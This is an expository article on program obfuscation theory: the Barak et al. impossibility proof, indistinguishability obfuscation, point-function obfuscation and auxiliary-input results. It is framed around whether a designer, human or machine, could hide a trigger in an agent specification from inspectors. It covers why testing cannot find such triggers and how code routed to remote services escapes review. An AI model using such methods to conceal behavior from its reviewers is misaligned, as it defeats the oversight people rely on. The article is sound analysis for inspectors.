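# Program obfuscation theory and whether a design's behavior can be hidden from inspectors

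## What it means to hide a program's behavior from someone who has the code

Program obfuscation means rewriting a computer program so that it still works but nobody can understand it, even with the full code. Software companies have done this informally for decades, often to keep users from modifying products such as games, and outsiders regularly undo it. *Obfuscation* (Buterin, 2026), a survey by a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, compares these methods to the Caesar cipher. Cryptographers later took up the stricter question of whether any procedure can make programs provably unintelligible, and what "unintelligible" would then mean.

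Whether a program's behavior can be hidden matters to anyone who must approve a program they did not write. Suppose a machine designs a working agent, a software system that acts on someone's behalf, and hands over everything needed to run it. This full description, the agent specification, may include source code, the numerical weights of a trained model and written prompts. The reviewer, or inspector, can read every line and run the agent as often as time allows. The reviewer wants to know how the agent will behave in use, including in situations that nobody tried. The question is whether the designer, a person or a machine, could have put something in the specification that the reviewer will not find.

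A program's behavior can be hard to determine even when every line is clear and nobody has tried to hide anything. *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* (Barak, 2016) gives a Python program of about ten lines that checks whether each even number from 4 upward is the sum of two primes and prints "Hello world!" at the first one that is not. Determining whether the program ever prints its message would settle Goldbach's conjecture, the eighteenth-century claim that every even number above 2 is such a sum. Obfuscation tries to create this kind of difficulty deliberately.

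### A method, a stored secret, a rare behavior

A designer might want to hide how a program works. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, imagine that Alice has found a faster way to factor integers. She wants to sell Bob a program that uses her algorithm to break one particular cryptosystem, without revealing the algorithm to him. Bob could see everything the program does and still not learn the method. This matters even to a reviewer who cares only about behavior, because understanding the method helps people predict what a program will do on inputs they have not tried.

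Hiding a secret stored in a program is different from hiding what the program does. In Barak's example, a man going on vacation leaves a colleague a program that contains the key to all his encrypted email. The program decrypts a message and shows it only if the message concerns one urgent project. He doesn't mind if the colleague knows what the program does, but he doesn't want her to be able to extract the key and read the rest of his email.

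Barak uses a credit card number to illustrate the limit of what obfuscation can hide. If a program outputs the number when someone types 0, every working version of the program will do the same, however scrambled its code. But a good obfuscator should leave no trace of the number if it appears only in a comment, where it has no effect on any output.

Rare behavior falls between those two cases. The design acts one way on almost every input and differently on a few, called triggers. The odd behavior is part of what the program computes, so anyone could in principle see it by running the program on a trigger, just as anyone could type 0 and get the card number. But they would have to know which input to try. Triggers can also have harmless uses. Barak and colleagues suggest that a software vendor could mark a copy of a program by changing its output at one random input and then using an obfuscator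 to hide the change. Still, a reviewer has more reason to worry about triggers than about a hidden method or key, because a program that hides a method or key may still do exactly what it appears to do.

### Why testing cannot exclude a trigger

Take a design that reads 64 bits of input and misbehaves on exactly one of the 2^64 possibilities, about 1.8 × 10^19. A random test hits the trigger with probability p = 2^−64, or about 5.4 × 10^−20. The chance that n independent tests hit it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is very nearly np as long as np is small. For a billion tests,

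10^9 × 5.4 × 10^−20 ≈ 5 × 10^−11,

or about 5 in 10^11. To get an even chance of finding the trigger, the reviewer would need some 1.3 × 10^19 tests, which at a billion per second take about 400 years. Every further bit of input doubles the figure, and an agent that reads a page of text takes in thousands of bits.

If a design runs correctly on a billion randomly drawn inputs, we can say with 95 percent confidence that it misbehaves on fewer than about 3 in a billion inputs drawn the same way. That is good evidence against accidental faults, provided that the inputs in real use resemble those in the test. It is almost no evidence against a hidden trigger, because someone who knows the trigger can send it deliberately.

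Choosing the tests cleverly does not help either. Barak and colleagues use a function with two secret strings, α and β, each k bits long. On input α it outputs β, and on every other input it outputs zeros. A reviewer who can only run the function and sees only zeros learns almost nothing except that none of the inputs tried was α. If α and β are chosen at random, any realistic tester's chance of ever seeing a nonzero output shrinks exponentially as k grows. To rule out a well-chosen trigger like α, reviewers need to do something other than run the design, and the obvious option is to read it.

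### The cryptographer's vocabulary

Most of the theory concerns circuits rather than programs in Python or C. A circuit is a program with a fixed input length, written as a network of AND, OR and NOT gates, and its size is the number of gates. For example, a circuit can check whether two bits x and y differ by computing (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y), which takes four gates. The restriction to circuits excludes little, because any program that runs for a bounded time on inputs of bounded length has an equivalent circuit.

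Black-box access means being able to run a program on chosen inputs and see the outputs without being able to read its code. Customers of an online currency converter have this kind of access. Sometimes it is enough to learn everything about the program. Hada (2000), in *Zero-Knowledge and Code Obfuscation*, gives the example of a function that takes a string x and flips its bits wherever a secret string s has a 1. If x is all zeros, the output is s. No obfuscator can protect s from someone who can run the program, so obfuscating the code is no better than leaving it unchanged.

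An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of its input. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes roughly n² steps, while trying every n-bit password takes 2^n. At n = 100, that is ten thousand steps against about 10^30. The theory assumes that inspectors are efficient in this sense. The assumption matters because an inspector with unlimited time could run a circuit on every possible input and find any trigger. The code contains all the information about the program's behavior, and obfuscation relies on the inspector having too little time to extract it.

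A quantity is negligible if it eventually shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the security parameter, a number n that sets sizes such as key length. For example, 2^−n is negligible, but 1/n³ is not. Suppose a reviewer receives one of two programs, chosen by a coin flip, and must say which it is. Blind guessing succeeds half the time, and the reviewer's advantage is how far their success rate exceeds that. Two things are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient algorithm can gain more than a negligible advantage in telling them apart. They may still differ in ways that unlimited computation would expose.

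A one-way function f is easy to compute and hard to invert. Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, illustrate this with password login. The computer stores f(password) instead of each password, and at login it applies f to what the user types and compares the result with the stored value. A thief who copies the whole directory still cannot log in. For this to work, they reckoned, f might take a million instructions to compute and should take at least 10^30 to invert. The function itself is public, so its security does not depend on keeping the code secret. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of cryptography assumes that they do.

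A pseudorandom function has a secret key, and its outputs look random to anyone without that key. Such a function would suit a military use that Diffie and Hellman describe. A radar sends an aircraft a fresh challenge, the aircraft encrypts it under a secret key and returns the result, and the radar checks the reply. An enemy can also send challenges and collect as many replies as it likes, but if the replies come from a pseudorandom function, they won't help it predict the reply to a new challenge. This protection assumes that the enemy has only the replies. Hada points out that it may fail once someone holds code with the key embedded in it. A code obfuscator is meant to restore the protection.

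### Two guarantees, and how they came about

The idea of hiding what a program does from someone who has its code is as old as public-key cryptography. Diffie and Hellman wanted an encryption procedure that they could publish without revealing how to decrypt. They thought they could get one by taking an ordinary encryption program with its key inside and making the code incomprehensible. It is already hard to work out what someone else's machine-language program does, and they reasoned that deliberate confusion could make it much harder. They needed what they called a "one-way compiler", which would translate readable code into unreadable code in a way that nobody could feasibly reverse. They had no construction and no definition of what counted as success.

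The first theoretical definitions came a quarter of a century later, when Hada proposed them in a 2000 paper mainly about zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true and reveal nothing else. The paper's first attempts show how easily such a definition can fail. If obfuscated code must yield nothing that black-box access would not, an adversary can defeat the definition by outputting the code it received, since black-box access generally does not provide code.

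Barak and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2001, avoided this problem by considering only single yes-or-no facts. Their main definition, virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscation, requires that if an efficient algorithm can learn such a fact from the obfuscated code, another efficient algorithm can learn it about equally often just by running the program. This guarantee would protect Alice's factoring method, the email key, and a trigger that testing cannot find, because having the code would help the reviewer no more than being able to run it.

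The same paper proved that no obfuscator can do this for all programs, by constructing some whose secrets anyone can extract from any working version of the code but nobody can efficiently extract by running them. It also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which requires that if two programs of equal size compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can distinguish their obfuscated versions. The definition doesn't cover programs that disagree on even one input, so whether iO can hide a trigger needs a separate argument.

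For twelve years nobody knew how to build iO for general programs, or whether it would be of much use. Goldreich, who co-wrote the 2001 paper, later admitted in online comments that he had been very sceptical about its uses. *Candidate Indistinguishability Obfuscation and Functional Encryption for all circuits* (Garg, Gentry and colleagues, 2013) gave a construction for all circuits of reasonable size and applied it to a long-standing problem in encryption. The construction was a "candidate" because its security depended on a new and largely untested mathematical assumption. Many variants followed, and cryptanalysts broke several of the assumptions behind them.

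*Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) put iO on a firmer footing by proving that it exists if four assumptions hold, all of which researchers had studied for reasons unrelated to obfuscation. One of them, learning with errors (LWE), is the assumption that no efficient algorithm can distinguish noisy linear equations in a secret from random data. None of the four has been proved. *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) recounts that in late 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced an algorithm that could in theory solve some of the puzzles designed to withstand quantum computers. LWE had appealed to cryptographers partly because they knew of no quantum attack on it, so news of this sort is a reason to keep treating the 2020 result as conditional.

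The 2001 theorem rules out a single procedure that achieves VBB obfuscation for every program. This gives reviewers limited reassurance, because a designer with something to hide needs to hide it in only one program. Barak and colleagues called their counterexample somewhat contrived and said that some precise form of unintelligibility might still be possible. Some people have nonetheless concluded that all obfuscation is impossible, and therefore that designers can't hide behavior from inspectors. Quanta Magazine, quoted in Slashdot's *Computer Scientists Achieve 'Crown Jewel' of Cryptography*, describes a talk on iO at which a bewildered audience member objected, "But I thought iO doesn't exist?" The listener had presumably taken the theorem, which is about VBB obfuscation, to cover every kind.

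Inspection can still be useful even though obfuscation exists. Wired covered the 2013 work under the headline "Cryptography Breakthrough Could Make Software Unhackable", which drove Amit Sahai, one of the researchers behind the work, into the comments section to clear up the confusion, according to Green's *Cryptographic obfuscation and 'unhackable' software* (2014). One reason inspection remains useful is the gap between hiding a method and hiding a trigger, and another is the amount of computation that general-purpose obfuscation requires. Buterin's *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026) estimates that the iO schemes with the most conservative assumptions would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run. A faster design rests on much less tested assumptions and is still out of practical reach. A reviewer who receives an agent that actually runs can therefore be fairly confident that nobody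 has put the whole of it through a general-purpose obfuscator of either kind. The reviewer can't rule out disguises that need less computation, or special-purpose methods that hide only a narrow class of functions, such as a check for one secret input.

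## The proof that no obfuscator can turn every program into a black box

Barak and colleagues proved that VBB obfuscation cannot work for every program. Their proof starts from two small programs that reveal a secret when someone runs one on the other's code. Extending this to a single circuit takes more work, and the details show which programs the theorem covers.

### The definition

An obfuscator O takes a circuit C and outputs a new circuit O(C), possibly making random choices along the way. Barak and colleagues require it to meet three conditions:

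- Functionality: O(C) computes the same function as C.
- Polynomial slowdown: for some fixed polynomial p, the size of O(C) is at most p(|C|), where |C| is the size of C.
- Virtual black-box property: for every efficient algorithm A that outputs a single bit, there is an efficient algorithm S and a negligible function μ such that, for every circuit C,

|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C(1^|C|) = 1]| ≤ μ(|C|).

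Here A stands for anything a reader might do with the obfuscated code to reach a yes-or-no answer. S^C means that S has only black-box access to C, and 1^|C| is a string of |C| ones, which gives S the size of the circuit. Cryptographers call S a simulator because it has to reproduce A's answers. Suppose A outputs 1 on 90 percent of the obfuscated copies of one program and on 50 percent of the copies of another. Then S must output 1 at almost exactly the same rates just by running the two programs. S can be different for each A, but the same S must work for every circuit.

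Without the limit on size, an obfuscator could trivially succeed by replacing a circuit with a complete table of its outputs, which reveals only what someone with black-box access could learn by querying the circuit on every input. For a circuit with 20 input bits, the table has about a million entries. With 128 input bits, it has 2^128, which is too many to store.

Barak and colleagues chose the weakest of the definitions they considered, in which A outputs a single bit, because a proof that no obfuscator can meet a weak requirement also rules out every stronger one. In the strongest version, A may output anything, and S must produce something computationally indistinguishable from it. Versions in between restrict A to outputs that stand in a fixed relation to the original program, or to the value of a fixed function of it. Barak and colleagues point out that the single-bit definition is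 already too weak for many of the things people wanted from obfuscation, so the negative result does not come from an overly demanding standard.

### Running one program on the other

Suppose first that a designer obfuscates two programs separately and gives both away. The designer picks two random secret strings α and β, each k bits long. Program C is the trigger function from the previous section, which outputs β on input α and zeros on every other input. Program D takes a program P as input, runs P on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

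D needs a time limit because some programs never stop. Barak and colleagues let C take 10 steps per bit of input, which is 1,280 steps when k = 128. An obfuscator may slow C down only by a known polynomial, so D can stop after a fixed number of steps without cutting off an obfuscated copy of C.

Anyone who has the code of both programs can run D on the code of C, and the output is always 1. This holds however scrambled the programs are, because C still turns α into β and D still checks for this. The person running D doesn't need to understand either program, only to have C in a form they can give D as input.

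Now consider a tester who has only black-box access. Let k = 128 and suppose that the tester makes 2^40 queries, about a trillion. Each query to C has a 2^−128 chance of being α. The tester can also write programs and submit them to D, but any given program turns α into some particular string, and the chance that this string is β is again 2^−128. As long as every answer is zero, the tester has almost nothing to guide the next query. The chance of ever seeing a nonzero answer is therefore at most

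2^40 × 2^−128 = 2^−88 ≈ 3 × 10^−27.

The one program that would make D output 1 is C, and the tester has no code for C to submit.

The contradiction comes from comparing C with a program Z that outputs zeros on every input. A reader who runs D on the code of Z gets 0 unless β is all zeros, which has probability 2^−128, so the reader can tell C from Z almost perfectly. If the obfuscator met the definition, some simulator would output 1 almost always when given access to C and D, and almost never when given access to Z and D. But a simulator that makes 2^40 queries gets the same answers in both cases except with probability 3 × 10^−27, so its probability of outputting 1 can differ between the two cases by at most that amount.

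The argument depends on C being hard to learn from its outputs. Hada's bit-flipping program, which reveals its secret string when run on all zeros, would not work in place of C, because after one query a tester could write their own copy and submit it to D. Barak and colleagues note that programs like Hada's are trivial to obfuscate under even the strongest definition. The obfuscator can query the program, work out what it computes and publish a fresh version. A tester could have worked out everything in that version too.

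### Joining the two programs

The definition concerns one program at a time, so Barak and colleagues join C and D into a single program with one extra input bit, a selector. The joint program runs C on the rest of the input if the selector is 0, and D if it is 1. Black-box access to it is equivalent to black-box access to both C and D. But a reader who has an obfuscated version can fix the selector at 0 or 1 to get working copies of C and D, and then run the copy of D on the copy of C.

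This proves that no VBB obfuscator can work for all programs that accept inputs of any length, which theorists model as Turing machines. The proof uses no unproved assumptions.

Circuits are harder because their input length is fixed, and the reader has to fit a description of the C copy into the input of the D copy. Both copies come from the same obfuscated circuit with one input bit fixed, so they are the same size, and Barak and colleagues assume that a circuit is always larger than its number of inputs. If D accepts descriptions of up to a million bits, the joint circuit has more than a million inputs, and the C copy taken from it is too large to fit. Making D's input longer does not help, because it makes the joint circuit and the C copy larger too. This problem does not arise when the designer obfuscates C and D separately, because the size of C then does not depend on how much D can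 accept.

The proof must also cover circuits. An obfuscator for Turing machines would give one for circuits, but the reverse may not hold, so circuit obfuscators could still exist even if Turing machine obfuscators do not.

### Testing a circuit gate by gate

Barak and colleagues solved the problem by rebuilding D so that a reader can submit a circuit in small pieces. The new D contains α, β and a secret key K for an encryption scheme that encrypts one bit at a time. To encrypt a bit b, the scheme picks a random string r and outputs the pair

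(r, f_K(r) XOR b),

where f_K is a pseudorandom function with a one-bit output. Anyone with K can compute f_K(r) and recover b. To anyone without K, encryptions of 0 and 1 look alike. The new D offers three services:

- A dispenser takes a number i and outputs an encryption of the i-th bit of α.
- A gate calculator takes two encrypted bits and a logical operation such as AND. It decrypts the bits, applies the operation and outputs the result in encrypted form.
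- A checker takes k encrypted bits. If they decrypt to β, it outputs α, and otherwise it outputs zeros.

With these services, a reader can run a circuit on α without knowing α. For example, the four-gate circuit from the previous section computes (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y). A reader who has encryptions of x and y sends them to the gate calculator twice, first with the operation OR and then with AND. The reader then uses the calculator to negate the second result, and again to combine that with the first using AND. After these four calls, the reader has an encryption of the circuit's output without having seen x, y or the output itself.

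A reader who has the code of C does the same on a larger scale. They collect the encrypted bits of α from the dispenser and use the gate calculator to evaluate C one gate at a time. Because C(α) = β, the result is an encryption of β. They send this to the checker, which outputs α.

This works however large the obfuscated C is. If K and the random strings are 128 bits long, an encrypted bit takes 129 bits. The input to the gate calculator is two encrypted bits plus four bits to specify the operation, or 262 bits. The input to the checker is 128 encrypted bits, or 16,512 bits. That is the longest input D needs, apart from a few bits to select the service. If C has a million gates, the reader makes a million calls to the gate calculator, 128 to the dispenser and one to the checker.

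A tester with black-box access can use the same services and run any circuit they have written on the encrypted α. But the result comes out encrypted, and the checker is useful only if that result is β. To get β, the tester would need a circuit that turns α into β, and the only one available is C. They cannot see C's gates, so they cannot run it on the encrypted α. They can run C as a black box, but to get β that way they would need the unencrypted α, which is what they are trying to find.

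Barak and colleagues still have to show that the encrypted bits and the gate calculator don't leak α in some subtler way. Since β is random and only the checker depends on it, a tester that has only D has almost no chance of sending the checker the right bits, so they can ignore the checker. They then show that if an efficient tester could distinguish encryptions of α's bits from encryptions of zeros, even with the help of the gate calculator, it could break the encryption scheme. An efficient tester is therefore almost no more likely to find α than if the dispenser gave out encryptions of zeros, which contain no information about α, so its chance of finding α is negligible.

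The scheme needs fresh random strings, but an ordinary circuit always gives the same output for the same input. D therefore contains a separate key for a second pseudorandom function, which it uses to compute random-looking strings from the input.

The encryption schemes this proof requires exist if and only if one-way functions do. So if one-way functions exist, no VBB obfuscator works for every circuit.

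### Dropping the assumption

If the obfuscator must be efficient, the result does not need to assume that one-way functions exist. Someone with an efficient VBB obfuscator could obfuscate a circuit that outputs a bit b on a secret input α and 0 everywhere else. A tester has almost no chance of finding α, so they can hardly do better than guess b. By the virtual black-box property, a reader of the obfuscated code can hardly do better either. Yet the obfuscated code determines b, because it computes the same function as the original.

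It follows that computing the obfuscated code from α, b and the obfuscator's random choices is easy, while inverting that computation is hard, so the computation is a one-way function. But if one-way functions exist, VBB obfuscators for all circuits do not. An efficient VBB obfuscator for all circuits would therefore imply its own impossibility, so none can exist, whether or not one-way functions exist.

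### Programs whose source anyone can recover

So far the reader of the code has learned only one bit, whether the program contains C or Z. Barak and colleagues stated the general result in this form in their 2001 conference paper. They described a family of functions with a yes-or-no property that is easy to compute from any working code but that testers can determine barely more accurately than by chance.

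The later journal version has a much stronger result, again assuming that one-way functions exist. Barak and colleagues add a third component, which outputs the full code of D and another random string γ on input α, and zeros on every other input. A reader who has any working version of the joint program first finds α with the gate-by-gate method. They then run C on α to get β, and the new component on α to get the code of D and γ. With these, they can write out the designer's original source exactly. This takes time roughly quadratic in the running time of their version, since they have to run the program about once for each of its gates. An efficient tester, however, can't distinguish γ from random bits.

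This is called an unobfuscatable family. Barak later called it curious that a program's source could be recovered from every equivalent program but not from black-box access. This is possible partly because the designer has put a copy of most of the source inside the program, locked under α, and any working code is enough to find α.

Even with unlimited time, an obfuscator could not hide the source of these programs. The recovery method works on every circuit that computes the same function, however that circuit was found, and it runs in time polynomial in the circuit's size. A machine designer far more capable than its inspectors could not hide the source either, as long as the versions it hands over are small enough to run.

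Barak and colleagues list two other concessions under which the obfuscator still fails. It need only work on a non-negligible fraction of the family, and it need only hide one particular bit from one particular reading method.

### Letting the obfuscated program make mistakes

An obfuscator might do better if the obfuscated program did not have to match the original exactly. But allowing it to differ on any small fraction of inputs is too permissive. C outputs zeros on every input except α, so an obfuscator could replace it with Z and be wrong on only one input. Barak and colleagues give the example of a program that checks digital signatures. Nobody without the signing key can find an input that it accepts, but a program that rejects everything is not a reasonable substitute.

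They therefore require that, for each input separately, the obfuscated program gives the right output with high probability over the obfuscator's random choices. This rules out replacing C with Z, but the original proof no longer works because the calls a reader makes to D depend on the gates of their copy of C. A malicious obfuscator could choose a copy of C, work out which calls it leads to, and corrupt D at exactly those inputs.

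Barak and colleagues repair the proof by changing D so that the reader can randomize the encrypted bits D produces. The copy of C then affects a call to the gate calculator only through two hidden bits and one of 16 possible operations, which makes 2 × 2 × 16 = 64 combinations. If the obfuscated program is wrong on any given input with probability at most ε, each of these calls goes wrong with probability at most 64ε. For small enough ε, the reader can expect to get through the whole circuit and recover the source.

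"On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs" left open whether an obfuscator could succeed if the obfuscated program only had to match the original on most inputs drawn from some fixed distribution. This is a natural standard for software that people judge by its average performance.

### What an inspector can conclude

The theorem shows that an inspector can sometimes learn things from a program's code that no feasible amount of testing would reveal. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can determine from a program's code whether the function it computes has a given nontrivial property. Barak and colleagues note that this and similar results might lead someone to suspect that the only useful thing to do with a program is to run it. Their unobfuscatable programs are a counterexample. An inspector can also dismiss any claim that a product turns every program into a black box.

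The theorem establishes only that there are some programs no obfuscator can hide. It does not imply that an inspector can read every program, and a designer is free to submit a different one. *Endogenous Interpretation* (2026) carefully describes VBB obfuscation as impossible "in general".

C on its own is a design with a trigger, and α is the input the inspector wants to find. D exposes α because it amounts to a tool for analyzing C that the designer has built into the same program. A designer who wanted to keep α secret would leave D out, and then the proof would provide no way to find it. An inspector could still find α if C's code stated it openly, but the theorem does not rule out a rewritten C that conceals it. Goldwasser and Kalai note in *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* that other researchers had already shown, under various complexity assumptions, how to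 obfuscate programs that recognize a single secret input.

The recovery method is also of little use as a general inspection tool, because it relies on knowing that a program belongs to this family and how its components fit together. An ordinary agent has no dispenser or checker for the method to call, so it would fail whether or not the agent had a trigger. Barak and colleagues left open a conjecture that code gives efficient readers no advantage over testing in deciding any property that depends only on a circuit's function and is defined for every circuit. Their theorem does not rule out that reading a program's code rarely reveals more than testing it.

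The circuit proof also requires the reader to have all the gates. Barak and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary device that every program can call. The device accepts a circuit, assigns it a random label, and later runs the circuit for anyone who supplies the label. With this device, efficient VBB obfuscation of circuits is possible. The obfuscated program consists of a label and an instruction to call the device, so a reader who opens it finds none of the circuit's gates. Similarly, an agent specification can send its hard decisions to a remote service that the inspector cannot open. The inspector can then read all of the local code but can only test the service by sending it inputs.

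### Whether it matters that the counterexample is contrived

Barak and colleagues concede that nobody would write the joint program for a practical purpose, and they remark that impossibility proofs usually rely on such examples. The theorem still holds, because one counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all programs. But it might be possible to set these strange cases aside and obfuscate everything else.

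They argue that excluding the counterexamples by limiting how much computation a program may need will not achieve much. The counterexample needs about as much computation as a pseudorandom function. If factoring large integers is hard, it fits even into circuits with a fixed number of layers, whose gates only check whether enough of their inputs are 1. A class of programs simple enough to exclude it would also exclude many of the cryptographic programs that people most want to obfuscate. They also built secure signature schemes, encryption schemes and pseudorandom functions whose keys anyone can recover from working code, so a weaker definition of obfuscation that still promised to protect every such key would be impossible to meet too.

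Those schemes are also contrived, but later results apply to programs that nobody designed to fail. These results use a stronger definition of obfuscation, in which the reader may also have extra information related to the program. Goldwasser and Kalai argued that obfuscation under this definition is unlikely to be possible for most programs of interest. Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014) proved in *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* that if indistinguishability obfuscation exists for all circuits, no family of pseudorandom functions can be obfuscated under this definition.

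The objection is stronger when the question is whether one particular program can be hidden. Barak and colleagues suggested looking for classes of programs defined by what they compute or how they are written, rather than by how much computation they need. Such a class could exclude everything that resembles D and still contain useful programs. It could also contain the programs that matter most to an inspector, because a designer who wants to hide a trigger needs only a check for one secret input, not anything like D.

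## Which functions can be hidden and which provably cannot

A designer can choose what kind of function to hide something in, so it matters to an inspector which kinds cannot be hidden. Cryptographers have answered this only for some classes of functions. Bitansky and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the classification was "still not well understood", and the proof for the largest class known to be hideable came three years later.

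### Functions with nothing to hide

A function is exactly learnable from queries if an efficient algorithm can run it on inputs of its choice and then write a program that matches it on every input. One example is a program in which each output bit is the XOR of some fixed set of input bits, possibly flipped. With 1,000 input bits, there are 2^1000 possible sets for each output bit, but 1,001 queries are enough to find the right ones. The all-zeros input shows which output bits are flipped. Setting a single input bit to 1 then shows which output bits depend on it, because those are the ones that change.

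Barak and colleagues point out that every exactly learnable function is trivial to obfuscate by publishing the program that the learning algorithm writes. Hada's bit-flipping program from the previous section is a simple example. The learned program leaves out the original programmer's method, but anyone who runs it can work out all of its behavior.

An inspector can rely on this only if they already know the function belongs to the class, because a program that computes such an XOR everywhere except at one trigger input will almost certainly give the same 1,001 answers.

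### Signature and encryption programs that give up their keys

The unobfuscatable family from the previous section has no practical use, but Barak and colleagues used it to build cryptographic programs that do. In a digital signature scheme, the owner of a secret signing key SK produces signatures that anyone can check with a public key. Barak and colleagues start with any secure scheme and add a random program U from the unobfuscatable family. U contains a random string γ that anyone can recover from working code but that testers cannot distinguish from random bits. The new signature on a message m has three parts:

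(Sign_SK(m), U(m), SK XOR γ).

Anyone checking the signature looks only at the first part. The last part is the signing key masked by γ. If the key were 1011 and γ were 0110, every signature would include 1101. Someone who sees only signatures cannot work out the key, because they don't have γ. But a person with any working version of the signing program also has a working version of U, so they can recover U's source, read γ from it and unmask the key.

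The new scheme is therefore as secure as the old one until its owner gives someone the signing program, and then it has no security, however thoroughly the owner scrambled the code. Barak and colleagues built private-key encryption schemes, message authentication codes and pseudorandom functions with the same defect. For the pseudorandom functions, they had to replace the zeros that U outputs on almost every input with the outputs of another pseudorandom function, because a function that nearly always outputs zeros does not look random.

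These examples rule out Diffie and Hellman's plan as a general method, because any compiler that turns private-key encryption programs into public ones would be unsafe on these schemes. The plan can still work for particular schemes. With any public-key encryption scheme, for example, the owner can publish the encryption program without giving away the decryption key.

Allowing the obfuscated program to make occasional mistakes does not rescue these schemes either. As the previous section explained, the reader gets around such mistakes by randomizing the encrypted bits they submit. If the program has a million gates and errs on any given input with probability at most 10^−12, the chance that any of the million gate calls goes wrong is at most

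64 × 10^6 × 10^−12 = 6.4 × 10^−5.

Readers had to be able to randomize the encryptions, but a tester who could choose the encryption scheme's random bits could break the scheme. Barak and colleagues solved this with a pseudorandom function f(x, r) that, for each fixed x, maps every r to a different output. A random r therefore gives a random output for any x, and someone who chooses r still can't predict the output.

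### Why restricting programs to simple ones does not help

A reviewer can't avoid these cases by accepting only programs that do very simple computations, because the unobfuscatable family fits even into TC0, the class of polynomial-size circuits with a fixed number of layers of threshold gates. A single threshold gate set at 51, for example, computes a majority vote among 101 inputs.

The proof assumes that it is hard to factor Blum integers, which are products of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Under that assumption, Naor and Reingold had already built pseudorandom functions in TC0. Program C only compares its input with a stored string, which takes very little computation. Program D mostly encrypts, decrypts and generates random-looking bits, all of which can be done with a pseudorandom function. D therefore needs only a few more layers than the pseudorandom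 function.

A limit strict enough to exclude D and much useful cryptography would still allow simple triggers. A program can check for one secret input with a single AND gate that has some inputs negated, which is far simpler than anything in D. Written plainly, the gate reveals the secret, so hiding the secret still requires some form of obfuscation.

### What changes when the reader has extra information

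The impossibility results for more natural programs assume the reader has extra information, and Goldwasser and Kalai argued that readers nearly always have some in practice. In one of their examples, Alice gives her assistant Bob an obfuscated program that decrypts her messages about travel, and later gives him another that decrypts her messages about recruiting. Both programs contain the same secret key, so a guarantee that covers each program separately may not cover the pair.

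They called such extra knowledge auxiliary input. It is dependent if it may be related to the particular program being hidden, as in Alice's case, and independent if it is fixed before the program is chosen at random from a publicly known class. If Bob also held a signing program from Carol, whose key is unrelated to Alice's, that program would be independent auxiliary input.

Goldwasser and Kalai proved, without any unproved assumption, that certain "filter functions" cannot be obfuscated with independent auxiliary input. A filter function computes an output for x only if the user also supplies a proof that x belongs to a particular set. For example, a program might sign a logical formula only if the user supplies values that make it true. The theorem applies when the set is NP-complete, meaning that membership proofs are easy to check and that every other problem with easily checked solutions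 reduces to deciding membership in the set. The function inside the filter can be a pseudorandom function, a secure encryption algorithm or a randomized signature algorithm, as long as the encryption and signature algorithms get their random choices from a secret pseudorandom function.

For dependent auxiliary input, they proved a conditional result about programs that publish a problem and reveal a secret bit only to someone who supplies a solution. If anyone can obfuscate such programs for even one NP-complete problem, then nobody can obfuscate any pseudorandom function, or any encryption or randomized signature algorithm of the kind just described. The same condition would also rule out obfuscating the decryption algorithm of any secure encryption scheme.

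Bitansky and colleagues removed both the filter and the either-or, but they needed new assumptions. They considered all function families with "super-polynomial pseudo-entropy", which roughly means that on some manageable list of inputs, an efficient tester cannot distinguish the outputs from values containing more randomness than a small circuit could store. These families include all pseudorandom functions, as well as encryption and randomized signature algorithms that generate their random choices pseudorandomly. The first assumption is that witness encryption exists, which lets someone lock a message so that only a person with a solution to a chosen problem can read it. If it does, none of these families can be obfuscated with dependent auxiliary input. The same is true with independent auxiliary input if iO exists for a special type of pseudorandom function whose key holder can change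 its output at one chosen input.

The proofs use the fact that an obfuscated program is a short description of many outputs. Suppose the program is a million bits long and the list contains two million inputs, each with a one-bit output. If the outputs were truly random, the chance that any million-bit program reproduced them all would be at most

2^1,000,000 / 2^2,000,000 = 2^−1,000,000.

A tester can collect all two million outputs but cannot efficiently find such a short program that reproduces them. A reader already has one, the obfuscated program itself. In the proof for dependent auxiliary input, the extra information is a secret bit, locked so that only someone with a short program for the listed outputs can recover it. The reader uses the obfuscated program to unlock it.

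Bitansky and colleagues also showed that forbidding auxiliary input does not fully solve the problem. The usual definition requires that a simulator exist for every reading method, but not that anyone know how to find it. They argued that a more meaningful definition would require one universal simulator that can imitate any reading method given its code. That requirement is equivalent to security with auxiliary input, so under the same assumptions, the same families of functions cannot be hidden.

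These theorems cover ordinary cryptographic functions but do not give inspectors a way to find hidden behavior. In the dependent case, someone who knows the program has to prepare the extra information, which already contains the secret. In the independent case, the reader learns a scrambled summary of the program's outputs on a public list of inputs, which anyone who knew the scrambling key could compute by testing the program. The theorems also do not apply to a check for one secret input, since its outputs on any list fixed in advance are almost certainly all zeros, which a short program can produce.

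### Hiding a password check

A point function outputs 1 on one input and 0 on every other. Goldwasser and Kalai compare it to a public program that checks a password. Canetti in 1997 and Wee in 2005 built the point-function obfuscators mentioned in the previous section, under different unproved assumptions. Their obfuscators meet a slightly weaker standard, in which the simulator's error can be made smaller than one over any chosen polynomial but need not be negligible.

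This guarantee is stronger than the one Diffie and Hellman wanted for login systems. If a computer stores f(password) and f is one-way, a thief cannot recover the whole password but might learn half of it. For example, a function that copies the first half of its input and applies a one-way function to the rest is one-way if the second half is long enough. An obfuscated point function must not reveal any yes-or-no fact about the password that the thief couldn't have learned by trying passwords.

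Obfuscation cannot protect a password that is easy to guess. If the owner picked from a list of a million common passwords, a thief can try them all on the obfuscated program. A designer who picks a random 128-bit string avoids this problem because there are too many possibilities to try.

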